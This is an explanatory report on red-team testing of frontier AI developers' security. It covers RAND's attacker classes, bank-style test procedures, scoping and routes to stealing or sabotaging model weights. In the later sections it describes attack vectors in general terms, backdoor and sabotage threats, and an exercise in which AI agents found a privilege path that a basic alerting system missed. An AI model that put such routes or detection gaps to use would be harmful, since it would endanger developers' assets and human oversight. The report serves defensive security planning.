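# Red-team security testing of AI developers' physical and cyber defences

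## What is tested, and against which attackers

A security red-teaming exercise is an authorised simulated attack on an organisation. The testers (the red team) pursue a goal that a real intruder would have, working through the organisation's networks, premises or staff, and most of the people defending it do not know about the test. The organisation learns whether its defences stop the intruders, whether anyone notices them, and how staff respond. Banks and nuclear plants already run regulated exercises of this kind. The same method applies to frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which now hold assets that criminals and foreign intelligence services may want.

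### Kinds of test

In AI, "red-teaming" often refers to model red-teaming, which means probing a model's outputs for harmful or unsafe behaviour rather than testing a developer's physical and cyber defences. For example, testers at a developer might spend a week trying to persuade a chatbot to explain how to culture a pathogen.

Cyber red-teaming and AI red-teaming have developed separately. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 69 papers about cyber red teams and 99 about AI red teams. None of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers covered scanning a network for weaknesses. Sinha and colleagues would merge the two fields, because attackers target the weakest part of a system, whether that is a model or a server. Opponents argue that AI differs so much from ordinary software that a cybersecurity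 framework would hold AI red-teaming back. Merging the fields makes some sense, since a few ways of stealing a model use the model's own interface, but that does not mean one kind of test can replace the other. A developer may have an excellent record of red-teaming its models without knowing whether an outsider could copy them from its servers.

In a security red-teaming exercise, the developer sets a goal and lets the testers choose how to reach it. For example, a developer that keeps its newest model on servers in a rented data centre might ask testers to copy a harmless marker file from the store that holds the model. The testers might start by telephoning the help desk instead of attacking the servers.

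A penetration test is an authorised search for exploitable weaknesses in a defined system, usually with the defenders' knowledge. For example, the developer might give testers two weeks with the gateway that passes customers' requests to the cluster, and ask for a list of every flaw they find. The developer would not learn from that list whether its night shift would notice an intruder.

In purple-teaming, attackers and defenders work together. The testers copy the marker file by a method they have announced, and the monitoring staff check whether an alert appears. If none does, they rewrite the detection rule and run the attack again. In a tabletop exercise, the participants only talk through a scenario. The head of security, a lawyer and the engineer on call might discuss a Friday-night alert that several terabytes have left the cluster, and settle who has the authority to cut the connection.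 In a paper audit, the auditor reviews policies, records and certificates and interviews staff. The auditor might compare the list of people with permission to read the model's files against the company's written policy, without trying to get in.

### What an attacker might want

Most discussion starts from the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. They carry the value of all the computing power, data and research that went into training. Most later work takes its vocabulary from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND. The study cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense and, according to RAND, needs only the model's architecture and hardware to run it. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the structure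 of the weights, and RAND estimated the cost of running the model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word).

A company can change a stolen password or revoke a stolen key, but it cannot recall stolen model weights. Whoever copies them has a complete working model, can run it on machines the developer cannot reach, and can pass on further copies. The developer's usual controls on misuse, such as monitoring queries and suspending accounts, work only on its own servers. Lisa Thiergart (2025), in the talk *Security*, added that thieves can also remove the model's safety training. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had "irreversibly leaked", citing press reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. This changes what counts as a good test result, because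 an alarm that sounds after the whole file has been copied out is worth much less to an AI developer than to a bank, which can sometimes reverse a fraudulent transfer.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier work to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. It reports that the computing power a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a nearly threefold gain each year. Someone who steals weights gets one model they can use at once, while someone who steals a training method can apply it to every model they build afterwards, if they have the chips, data and engineers to do so.

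Insights also leak differently from weights. Frontier weights fill terabytes and, in a well-run company, are stored on a few servers. An insight may be a few lines of pseudocode that exist in a chat log, a slide deck and several people's heads, and it can escape in casual conversation. The 20 experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted consistently ranked human intelligence gathering as their top concern, including employees who talk too much. Testers who only try to smuggle out a large file will not learn how easily insights leak.

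Some attackers would rather sabotage a model than steal it. Sella Nevo, the lead author of the 2024 study, lists malicious modification and sabotage alongside theft. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants backdoors in an AI system to use in wartime. The backdoors don't affect the company's profits in peacetime, so it has little commercial reason to look for them. Thiergart described a slower kind of damage, in which an intruder tampers with the training data or the model so discreetly that the developer sees only disappointing results and wasted computing power.

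An attacker's crudest goal is to halt a data centre. Sinha and colleagues count disruption of training, and of the systems that serve a model to users, among the ordinary security risks of AI. It is uncertain how much a stoppage would matter. Thiergart argued that if AI systems come to do most AI research, and two rival developers are nearly level, one that is shut down for days or weeks might never catch up. She also said that nobody knows how long a delay would have to be to have this effect.

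RAND's 2024 study covered only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, not integrity or availability, so a developer that rates highly on its scale may still be vulnerable to sabotage. Protecting weights can also conflict with keeping systems available. At its highest level of defence, RAND puts security so far ahead of availability that engineers may not connect an outside device to an isolated network, even to fix a critical fault. Whoever commissions an exercise has to choose first which asset the defenders must protect, because shutting down a cluster during an attack would count as success if the exercise is about theft but as failure if it is about keeping the service running.

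### Thirty-eight ways to reach the weights

RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them staff at frontier AI companies, and compiled 38 attack vectors in nine categories. Each vector is a distinct way of getting closer to a model's weights. RAND included a vector if it found evidence of real use, if several experts vouched for real but unpublished cases, or if most of the experts who commented thought the vector was new but likely.

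| Category | Vectors | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting software that the developer has not updated |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a login |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Using a deliberate backdoor in a security product |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding an extra, less secure copy of the weights |
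| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Making a system run code by means of a prompt |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretapping |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Planting a small device in an office |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Going through a vendor that holds sensitive information |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee, or placing a candidate in a job |

Conventional hacking, the first four rows, accounts for 15 of the 38 vectors, so an exercise confined to networks does not test most of the list. RAND warns that extra spending on one category does not make up for a weakness in another, because each can be an independent path to the weights. A developer may secure its main store perfectly and still have the model stolen from a copy that a researcher forgot. For algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 vectors, six of them specific to insights,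 such as shoulder surfing and the risk from former employees.

The experts then scored each vector from 1 to 5 for how likely a given class of attacker would be to carry it out in a single operation. They assumed the victim was an average technology company with only basic defences. They broadly agreed about conventional hacking and weaker attackers, but disagreed a good deal about physical intrusion, supply chains, human intelligence and what the best-resourced states can do. RAND suspects that its estimates are too low, since most state operations never become public. The experts judged eight vectors probably infeasible for criminals and insiders but feasible for states, so a developer that plans only against criminals could overlook all eight.

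### Five classes of attacker and five levels of defence

RAND sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the resources behind one operation. Each class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, and a system at that level should withstand attackers of that class. Its staffing and budget figures for these classes are all rough upper bounds.

| Class | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget | Matching defence |
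|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | 1 | Several days | $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunist | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate, industrial spy or insider | 10 | Several months | $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored group, standard operation | 100 | A year | $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | Most capable state, top-priority operation | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion | SL5 |

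OC3 covers both ten experienced hackers who start with no access and a disgruntled senior researcher who has little money but already works inside. RAND grouped them because defending against either costs about the same, although the measures differ. An exercise "at OC3" therefore needs to specify which of them the testers are playing. Attackers in the two state classes have greater advantages than money. They can intercept communications and work under legal cover, and RAND estimates that the top nations can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year. They also reuse tools they have already paid for, so the cost of one attack understates the resources behind it.

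RAND defines the higher security levels more cautiously. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. The experts agreed closely about what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed about the levels above. Some maintained that the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, and others that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

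Five hired testers working for six weeks provide a little over half a person-year of effort, while an OC4 operation has about a hundred person-years. Testers can narrow the gap if the developer gives them some inside access to start with, but they cannot obtain a state's wiretaps or its stock of undisclosed software flaws. Nevo proposes that the US government fill this gap with quarterly "live-fire" exercises led by the National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA, using techniques that commercial testers cannot replicate.

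The size of an attacking team is also becoming a poorer guide to what it can do, because AI models now do some of the work. RAND's scores describe what was feasible in 2024, and RAND warned that some could change substantially. The 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the time from discovering a software vulnerability to confirming a way to exploit it at 9.7 months in 2022 and 10 hours now. If that is even roughly right, ten people with good models may be able to do what RAND thought only a state could, and a developer that has planned for OC3 by counting people has underestimated what those attackers can do.

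In 2024 RAND had already listed eight urgent priorities for AI developers, including engaging "advanced third-party red-teaming that reasonably simulates relevant threat actors". It judged most of the eight feasible within about a year and said frontier developers had not yet fully implemented them. RAND's benchmarks include red-teaming from SL2 upwards, and the red-teaming becomes more rigorous at each level.

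### Where developers stand

Thiergart, who co-leads a cross-industry group working towards SL5, estimated in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving solidly into SL3, that a few might be starting on some of SL4, and that some were much lower. She said that this was her own estimate and that the information was not public, so it should be weighed as the judgement of someone who deals with these companies.

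A year later, little had changed. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes the security of frontier companies as "broadly equivalent" to SL3. It credits Anthropic with one SL4 measure, allowing only approved programs to run, and with limits on outgoing data that approach the SL4 standard. Anthropic enforces those limits in the network, whereas RAND calls for enforcing them in hardware. According to the essay, less public detail is available about OpenAI.

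The same essay lists lapses that seem at odds with its rating. In April 2026, it reports, an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model on limited release. In March, a misconfigured content system had revealed information about that model early, and Anthropic had also exposed the source code of Claude Code by mistake. The experts in RAND's 2026 study thought even an OC1 amateur could exploit misconfiguration. Still, the essay does not report that anyone copied weights. A company can be strict about protecting its weights and careless elsewhere, but an outsider cannot tell from these incidents whether this is true of Anthropic.

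There is less doubt that developers fall short of SL5, the top of the scale. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not currently achievable. Nevo says that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. The Institute for Security and Technology's page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* also places current best practice at frontier developers below SL5.

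RAND defines each level by the attackers it should stop, then lists benchmark measures that it expects to stop them, though it stresses that the list is not a compliance standard. "About SL3" could therefore mean either that a company has adopted roughly the measures listed for SL3 or that it could stop roughly the attackers SL3 describes. An outside observer can sometimes learn which measures a company has adopted, but this doesn't show whether they would stop ten capable people with a million dollars. Neither Thiergart nor the 2026 essay cites a test in which such a team tried.

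## Setting the scope, the team and the rules

The result of an exercise depends heavily on choices the developer makes before testing begins: which attacker the testers imitate, what they try to reach, how long they have and which methods they may use. AI developers have no agreed procedure for making these choices, but banks do, and most of it also applies to AI developers.

### The procedure that banks follow

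Regulators in the UK and the EU run threat-led penetration tests, the financial sector's form of red-teaming, in which testers attack a bank's live systems using plans based on intelligence about real attackers. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* divides the UK scheme, CBEST, into initiation, threat intelligence, penetration testing and closure. The EU scheme is TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-based Ethical Red Teaming). The European Central Bank (ECB)'s *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) has the same steps but groups the intelligence work and the live attack into one testing phase. Significant banks in the EU must undergo such a test at least every three years, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025). The ECB also offers the framework to organisations outside finance.

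| Phase | Time under TIBER-EU | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation (CBEST: initiation) | Up to 6 months | A control team, contracts with the testers, a risk assessment, and a scope document for the board to approve |
| Threat intelligence | 4 to 6 weeks | A report on likely attackers and the target's weak points, with at least three attack scenarios |
| Live test (CBEST: penetration testing) | 2 to 3 weeks of planning, then at least 12 of attack | A test plan, a log of everything the testers did, and a record of which objectives they reached |
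| Closure | Up to 18 weeks, plus the authority's review | Reports from attackers and defenders, a joint replay of the attack, a summary, a repair plan and a signed attestation |

The planning figures in the ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) total 60 to 63 weeks, of which the testers may spend only 12 attacking. An AI developer may well replace its best model during a test that long. Its scope document should therefore refer to "the store that holds the newest model" rather than a particular model or cluster, or the testers may attack something that no longer matters.

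The ECB does not grade tests as a pass or a fail, and it describes them as "snapshots rather than comprehensive assessments". Its attestation confirms only that the bank ran the exercise properly, so a bank can receive one even if the testers reached every objective. If an AI developer announced that it had "completed" an exercise under similar rules, the announcement would not show how well its defences held.

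Every TIBER-EU test also has a test manager, an official from the authority, who approves the scope, the intelligence report and the test plan. The test manager can refuse to recognise the test if the bank breaks the rules, lets its defenders find out about the test or doesn't run it in the right spirit. An AI developer that tests itself voluntarily has no such official. It could appoint an outsider who reports to the board, but that person would have only the powers the developer chose to grant.

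### The attacker and the objective

In TIBER-EU, an outside intelligence firm proposes which attackers the test should imitate. It studies who has attacked similar organisations and how, then searches as an intruder would for leaked passwords, exposed software and revealing posts by employees of the bank being tested. The bank chooses at least three scenarios from the firm's list. Together, they must threaten the availability of a service, the integrity of data and the confidentiality of information. At most one may depart from known threats, for instance by using methods that nobody has yet seen but that the firm expects.

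AI developers probably have fewer known attacks to copy, and a developer that imitates only the intruders who were caught may be preparing for the clumsier ones. It can also start from RAND's operational capacity classes, picking one, say OC4, and describing one plausible attacker within it, including whether that attacker has recruited an employee.

The choice also depends on what the developer can buy. According to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), commercial testers can generally imitate OC3 attackers and some OC4 attackers, though often at a high price, but no commercial service can fully simulate OC5 attackers. The paper proposes that the field write specifications for top-tier red-teaming, setting out the team, resources and permissions that a credible test needs for each class of attacker. No such standard exists yet for the most demanding tests.

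The paper comes from Irregular, an AI security company, with RAND and five other organisations. The researchers interviewed senior experts, then held a workshop where 14 people from industry, government and civil society refined and scored a list of priorities. Seven more experts judged how hard each priority would be to carry out. The researchers combined importance, difficulty and the amount of work already under way into a score for cost-effectiveness, where "cost" includes effort as well as money. Red-teaming specifications ranked second on this score, behind a shared library of security resources, but did not reach the top ten for importance. The experts therefore seem to have regarded them as worth the effort, but not as one of the field's greatest needs.

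Irregular has a financial interest in this result, because it sells red-teaming to AI developers and governments. Three of the twelve authors work there, including two co-founders with equity, and its researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. The paper discloses all of this and lists the red-teaming specifications among the recommendations that could expand Irregular's market. RAND also had independent reviewers check whether the method or the recommendations favoured the companies involved. The ranking is still the opinion of a little over 20 people, and it supports only the claim that the specifications are worth writing. After the workshop, expert authors proposed what the specifications should contain. Gekker and colleagues admit a limit on Irregular's own product when they say that nobody sells a full OC5 test. But their remedy is a larger and more intrusive exercise,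 which a firm like Irregular would be well placed to run.

Once the developer has chosen an attacker, it needs a pass-or-fail objective for the testers. The ECB has each bank list its critical functions (ten at most, as a rule of thumb), the systems behind them, and at least one "flag" for each system in scope. A flag is a specific goal the testers must achieve. If the bank leaves out a critical function, it must explain why in the scope document.

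An AI developer's list might include training, storing the weights, serving the model to customers, and the research containing its algorithmic insights. The flags should be harmless to capture but as hard to reach as the real asset. For theft, the testers can copy a marker file that has the same protections as the weights. The file should also be as large as the weights, since a limit on outgoing data that would stop a real theft might let a small file through. For sabotage, the testers can alter a dummy record in the training data, and for disruption they can show that they control the cluster's off switch without using it.

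Under the ECB's approach, a bank's flags (the testers' targets) are on its critical systems, but the testers may enter through any of the bank's IT systems and move between them to reach the flags. An AI developer can reasonably decide that its recruitment database shouldn't be a target. But if it also forbids the testers to pass through that database, it excludes a path that a real intruder could use.

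### The testers and what they may do

The ECB requires an outside firm for the intelligence work and strongly encourages banks to hire outside testers too. Internal testers know which alarms exist and may have stopped noticing the oddities of their own systems. A bank may use internal testers only in exceptional cases and with the test manager's approval. Their team must have a leader and at least two others who have worked at the bank for a year. The EU's detailed rules, which the website Springlex (2025) reproduces, require external testers to supply at least five references from earlier assignments.

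A team that meets the banking standard may still know little about AI. Gekker and colleagues want testers who understand both ordinary security and AI systems, because a conventional team may overlook the infrastructure that trains and serves models, the model copies saved during training, or an internal AI tool that could speed up an intruder's work. They also want the specification to state how many person-years of elite expertise the developer must pay for, along with a separate operating budget. They concede that overly rigid specifications may drive some developers away, but vague ones let a company run a weak test and claim it complied.

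How the developer chooses and pays the testers also affects what they report. A firm that hopes to be hired again has some reason not to embarrass its client. Gekker and colleagues suggest approving elite firms in advance and rewarding them for thorough discovery. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar protections for audits of AI companies: disclosure of financial ties, standard terms so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and a cooling-off period before anyone moves between a company and its auditor. A developer could write most of these measures into a red-teaming contract.

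Testers can copy only as much of the attacker's behaviour as their permissions allow. Gekker and colleagues list tactics that a demanding test may need: running malicious code, deceiving staff, installing malware, testing physical security, and using human intelligence methods, real or simulated. The ECB allows much of this, including trying to enter a building to plant a device, provided the bank formally consents and nobody breaks the law. It forbids testers from blackmailing, threatening or bribing employees.

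The ban on bribery leaves a gap in the test, because bribing an employee is one of the routes RAND lists for stealing the weights. A developer can partly fill this gap by assuming that a bribe has worked. The control team gives the testers access to a researcher's account, and the testers find out what a corrupt researcher could take. This does not show how easily a real researcher could be bribed, which no lawful exercise could fully measure.

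A developer can authorise attacks on its own systems, but it may rent its computers from a cloud provider and its floor space from a data-centre company. Testers need separate authority to enter those buildings. For outsourced systems, the ECB recommends that banks negotiate service contracts that allow testing on the supplier's infrastructure. Without such a clause, an AI developer may be unable to test the place where it keeps its model weights.

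### Assumed breach

A real intruder may spend months getting in, while hired testers have a fixed number of weeks and must obey the law. In an assumed breach, the developer partly compensates for these limits by giving the testers a foothold, such as an employee's account or a connection inside the network. The ECB calls this a "leg-up". A leg-up can also be information, such as a diagram of a system that outsiders would normally have to work out for themselves.

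The ECB limits this help. Any information given should be something an advanced attacker could have obtained with more time and no legal or ethical constraints. The control team should not hand over the flag itself or turn off security controls. The control team and the test manager must both approve each foothold, and the team logs it so that later readers can tell which results depended on help.

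Under TIBER-EU, the testers list in the test plan the footholds they expect to need from the control team, with deadlines. If they haven't got past a certain stage by the agreed date, the control team gives them the next foothold. This lets them test the outer defences properly without using all their time on them. The control team has to prepare each foothold in advance, because an urgent request for an unusual account could alert the staff who aren't meant to know about the test.

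For OC5, Gekker and colleagues would rely on assumed breach much more heavily. They would give testers:

- an insider's credentials;
- network access of the kind that a zero-day (a software flaw still unknown to the software's maker) might provide;
- physical access to facilities;
- full knowledge of how the systems work, informed by realistic intelligence about the adversary.

These footholds give the red team much of what a state's spies and hackers would obtain, but not the state's manpower or its ability to keep trying. Gekker and colleagues accept that OC5 expertise is scarce and say that a specification would have to compensate, but they do not say how. Like Nevo, they suggest tests run by governments, which can draw on concrete intelligence.

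Assumed breach also leaves the developer with less information. Testers who start with a researcher's account never discover how hard it is to steal one, and the defenders lose their first chance to catch the intruders. Executives may also dismiss the findings because the testers had a head start. The developer can partly address these problems by letting the testers attack unaided for the first few weeks. It should also include the testers' starting access when it states the result, as in "testers who already had a researcher's account copied the marker file in nine days", so that readers know the result describes the defences between that account and the weights.

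### Who knows, and who can stop it

The control team manages the exercise from inside the organisation. The ECB wants it as small as possible, with a leader, a few people who know the business and its systems, and a senior executive who can settle disputes in confidence. If a supplier runs some of the systems, a trusted manager from that supplier can join. The leader may come from outside the organisation but cannot also work for the testers or the intelligence firm.

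The ECB's weekly estimates add up to roughly 410 to 950 hours for the leader and 250 to 530 for each of the others over the whole test. Most of them have to fit this around their ordinary jobs without telling their colleagues what they are doing. The ECB suggests that they sign confidentiality agreements, partly to protect themselves, because their behaviour may start to look suspicious.

Everyone else stays unaware of the test, including the monitoring staff and the suppliers' employees. The exceptions are the board, which needs to know about the risks, and an occasional specialist such as a lawyer. If the defenders learn of the test, they may watch more closely than usual, and the organisation won't find out how they would respond to a surprise. The ECB may withhold the attestation if the bank or its control team warns them.

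Because the test is secret, the defenders will also treat the attack as real. They may shut down important servers, notify a regulator or call the police. The control team therefore needs people senior enough to hear about an alarm before anyone reports it outside the organisation. The ECB tells the control team to step in only if the response would harm the business or draw in outsiders who should not be involved, and to reveal as little as possible when stepping in. Stepping in too early spoils the test of the defenders' response. At an AI developer, where a shutdown could interrupt an expensive training run, the control team should decide beforehand how much lost computing time it will accept.

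The rules of engagement put these decisions in writing. The test plan under TIBER-EU records:

- the permitted and forbidden techniques, with ethical limits on deceiving staff;
- how the testers will protect people's privacy;
- each expected route to a flag, with its footholds and dates;
- the schedule for getting in, moving through the systems and getting out;
- whom to call in an emergency, and how often the testers report.

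The control team can halt the attack at any time if it fears damage. It can also suspend the test in exceptional circumstances, for example if the testers find that a real intruder got in before them.

If an employee catches the testers, the control team proposes a way to continue the test in secret, which the test manager has to approve. As a last resort, the testers can switch to a limited purple-teaming exercise, and that time still counts towards the 12-week minimum. Two banks could both report 12 weeks of testing even if the defenders at one knew about the attack for part of that time.

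### Containing the testers' access

By the end of a good exercise, the testers hold working credentials, hidden access to the developer's systems and a list of its weaknesses, which is much of what a thief would want. A tester could misuse these or lose them to someone who steals a laptop. A state that finds the developer hard to attack may also target the small firm hired to test it.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) examines a related problem, the danger of giving outside evaluators access to a closed model. The Google-supported study draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts. It identifies seven kinds of risk, at least four of which apply equally to intrusion testers: theft of the model, accidental exposure, compromised credentials, and access that persists after the work is over. The protections come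 from ordinary security practice. Outsiders should receive only the access and data they need, and only for a limited time.

These principles are hard to apply to red-teaming, because the testers' job is to gain access that nobody gave them, so the developer cannot know in advance everything they will reach. The developer can limit the damage by making sure they never need to touch the real weights, which is one purpose of the marker file. It can also show the most sensitive documents to a few named testers on its own premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for auditors.

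The ECB also sets protections for the contract and the clean-up. Testers must meet security standards at least as strict as the client's, destroy the data they collect and report any security breach they suffer. They log what they do, and documents refer to the bank by a code name so that a stray report doesn't reveal whose weaknesses it describes. When the attack ends, the testers disable their remote controls and remove their malware, and the organisation changes or deletes the passwords and keys they obtained. Someone also has to check the backups, because any made during the test may contain the testers' tools, and restoring one months later could reinstall them.

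A standard "at least as strict as the client's" is harder to meet when the client is a frontier AI developer, because few small firms could afford to protect their own offices against a state. A developer also has to trust its testers more as their imitation of OC5 becomes more realistic. Gekker and colleagues say that specifications should define how to share highly privileged information safely with testers, but they leave the method open.

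### How a scope gets weaker

Requests that each sound sensible can make an exercise useless, even if nobody means to rig it. A finance department may trim the team, a lawyer may remove the risky tactics, and an engineer may ask the testers to leave a fragile system alone. Gekker and colleagues say that organisations frequently under-resource their testers or restrict what they may attack, although they give no figures for how often. Someone without technical knowledge can find most of an exercise's weak points by reading the contract.

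| Term in the contract | What may go untested | What a reader should look for |
|---|---|---|
| A small team | Routes that need specialists, such as AI systems or buildings | The total in person-weeks, and the skills of each tester |
| A short window | Slow, quiet attacks | Weeks of live attack, counted apart from planning and reporting |
| Forbidden tactics | Whole categories of attack, such as deceiving staff | A foothold that stands in for each forbidden tactic |
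| Excluded systems | Paths through neglected machines | Whether the testers may still pass through the system |
| Footholds "if the developer agrees" | The inner defences, if the outer ones hold | Named footholds with dates |
| The test ends on detection | How well the defenders remove an intruder | A list of stop conditions that leaves detection out |

Some restrictions are justified, such as forbidding testers to bribe the developer's staff or to risk corrupting a model that customers use. A careful scope gives the reason for each restriction and, where possible, a substitute, rather than only listing what the testers may not do.

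The ECB's attestation helps outsiders with some of this. It has to record the length of the live attack in calendar days, whether the bank used internal testers, whether the outside firms met the required standards, and which critical functions were in scope but went untested. It need not give the number of testers, so it may not distinguish a team of three from a team of thirty. It also need not mention any purple-teaming during the attack, although the more confidential summary report must. An outsider who is shown only a certificate should ask about both the team's size and any purple-teaming.

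### A scope for an invented developer

Calder Reach is an imaginary AI developer with 600 employees, one office, and a training cluster in a rented data centre. It wants to know whether a leading state-sponsored group (OC4) could steal or sabotage its newest model. All the numbers in its one-page scope are illustrative.

| Item | Terms |
|---|---|
| Attacker | An OC4 group on a standard operation, with one recruited employee |
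| Objectives | Copy a marker file as large as the newest model; alter a dummy record in the training data; reach the controls that could halt the cluster, without using them |
| Team | 8 testers: 4 for networks, 2 for buildings and staff, 2 with experience of large AI systems; 2 intelligence analysts in support |
| Time | 5 weeks of intelligence, 3 of planning, 16 of live attack, 10 of reports and joint replay |
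| Operating budget | $300,000 for equipment, software and travel, on top of fees |
| Footholds | None in weeks 1 to 4; a researcher's laptop and account from week 5; a connection inside the cluster's network, with system diagrams, from week 9 |
| Permitted | Deceptive calls and emails, custom malware, entry to the office and data centre with written authority, and attacks through suppliers that have consented |
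| Excluded | The real weights and customer data; bribes, threats and blackmail; employees' homes, families and personal accounts; power, cooling and fire systems |
| Pause if | Anyone finds signs of a real intruder, training slows by more than 2%, or the defenders are about to call the police |
| End if | Someone is hurt, or the testers lose control of a tool or a credential |
| Control team | The chief operating officer, a deputy head of security (leader), a cluster engineer, a lawyer, and one manager from the data-centre company |
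| Unaware | Everyone else except the board and the outside reviewer, including monitoring staff, help desk and guards at both companies |
| Changes | An outside reviewer who reports to the board must approve any change to this page |

The eight testers provide 128 person-weeks of live attack, or about two and a half person-years. That is about a fortieth of RAND's upper bound for an OC4 operation, and the two footholds are meant to make up as much of the difference as possible. The researcher's account replaces the bribe that the testers may not offer, and the connection inside the cluster replaces an undisclosed software flaw.

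Suppose that the testers get nowhere for eight weeks and then copy the marker file in week 11. Calder Reach would then know that its inner defences fail against an intruder who already has a connection inside the cluster, but not whether an OC4 group would get that far. Eight weeks of resistance to such a small team is only weak evidence that it wouldn't. If the testers never reach the file, the result counts only modestly in the developer's favour, because a real group could use far more people and try again the next year.

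An executive could easily spoil the page by striking out the week 9 foothold to save money. Calder Reach could still call the exercise an OC4 test, even though the testers might spend all 16 weeks on the office network and never test the defences around the weights.

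## Testing the digital route to the model weights

To steal model weights over a network, an intruder has to gain a foothold, widen that access, reach a system that holds the weights or the training code, and send a copy out. A cyber exercise goes through the same four stages. The testers log the time of every step, and the developer compares their log with what its monitoring staff noticed. Even if the testers succeed, the comparison shows how far they got before anyone reacted.

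### The four stages

| Stage | What the testers do | What the defenders should see | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foothold | Take over one employee's account or machine | A login from a new device, or an unfamiliar program on a laptop | No alert, or one that nobody reads until Monday |
| Wider access | Look for more passwords, permissions and machines | An account trying systems that its owner never uses | The account gains an administrator's powers and nobody asks why |
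| Weights or training code | Open the marker file that stands in for the weights | A person or program reading the store for the first time | A log records the access, but no one checks the log |
| Copying out | Send the marker file to a server outside | A large or steady flow to an unknown destination | The transfer finishes, or staff notice it but lack the authority to cut the connection |

Defenders often miss the first stage, because a login with stolen credentials looks much like an ordinary one. Many exercises skip part of this stage by giving the testers a foothold in advance. Defenders have a better chance of noticing the second stage, because intruders who don't know the network have to explore it.

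The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, showed how this stage can go wrong in an exercise on its own systems. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week search for weaknesses in a staging copy of its research platform. The copy held no real data but had the same detection systems as the live platform. The attackers were AI agents (models that carry out a series of actions by themselves), some working alone and some under a security researcher's control. Starting with an ordinary researcher's access, they found a five-step path into other users' work and data that didn't require those users to click on anything. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

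One basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced system flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to take on other credentials. AISI describes the flagged behaviour as aggressive, so a more patient intruder might have set off fewer alerts. The account does not cover how quickly staff responded, which a full exercise would also measure.

At the third stage, the defenders' task depends on what the testers are trying to steal. Only a few programs should read the finished weights, so the developer can treat any other access as an emergency. Training code is harder to monitor because many researchers open it every day, and a thief copying it may look like an employee reading a colleague's work.

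Defenders have to remove the testers as well as notice them. If staff reset one stolen password and close the case, the testers may still have other ways in. Gekker and colleagues list responses specific to AI companies, such as isolating the servers that run a model, freezing fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and returning to a version known to be safe. These steps interrupt paying customers or researchers, so someone needs clear authority to order them. An exercise can measure how long the night shift takes to find that person.

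### Targets that ordinary testers miss

Five parts of an AI developer's systems are easy for a conventional team to overlook.

**Model-serving systems** answer customers' requests. A developer can encrypt its weights in storage and in transit, but an ordinary server has to decrypt them to use them. Gekker and colleagues say that only special hardware that isolates a computation from the rest of the machine can protect the weights during use. Testers should therefore find out whether control of a serving machine is enough to obtain the weights. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends hardening every application that uses the weights and connecting each one to the model through a narrow interface.

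The same paper warns of a slower theft that needs no break-in. An attacker can send a model many queries and use the answers to recover approximate weights or details of its architecture, or to train an imitation. An exercise can test this route by checking whether staff notice a customer whose queries follow this pattern.

**Checkpoints** are copies of a model that the developer saves during training. They can represent months of computing. Researchers have good reasons to copy them for experiments, and some copies may end up in places with weaker protection than the main store. Google DeepMind's paper lists detecting and correcting improper storage among the defences a developer needs. The control team could test this by leaving marker files where a careless researcher might leave a checkpoint, then seeing whether the developer's scans find them before the testers do.

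**Experiment pipelines** run researchers' code on the training cluster, so an unfamiliar program is normal there, not the warning sign it would be in an accounts department. In AISI's exercise, one researcher's ordinary access provided a route to other people's work. Testers should check whether an experiment submitted by one person can reach another's files or use the pipeline's own credentials.

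**Training-data controls** govern what a model learns from. Testers can try to add or alter a harmless dummy record and see whether anyone can later trace the change to them. Finding out whether a malicious change would affect the finished model requires a different kind of test.

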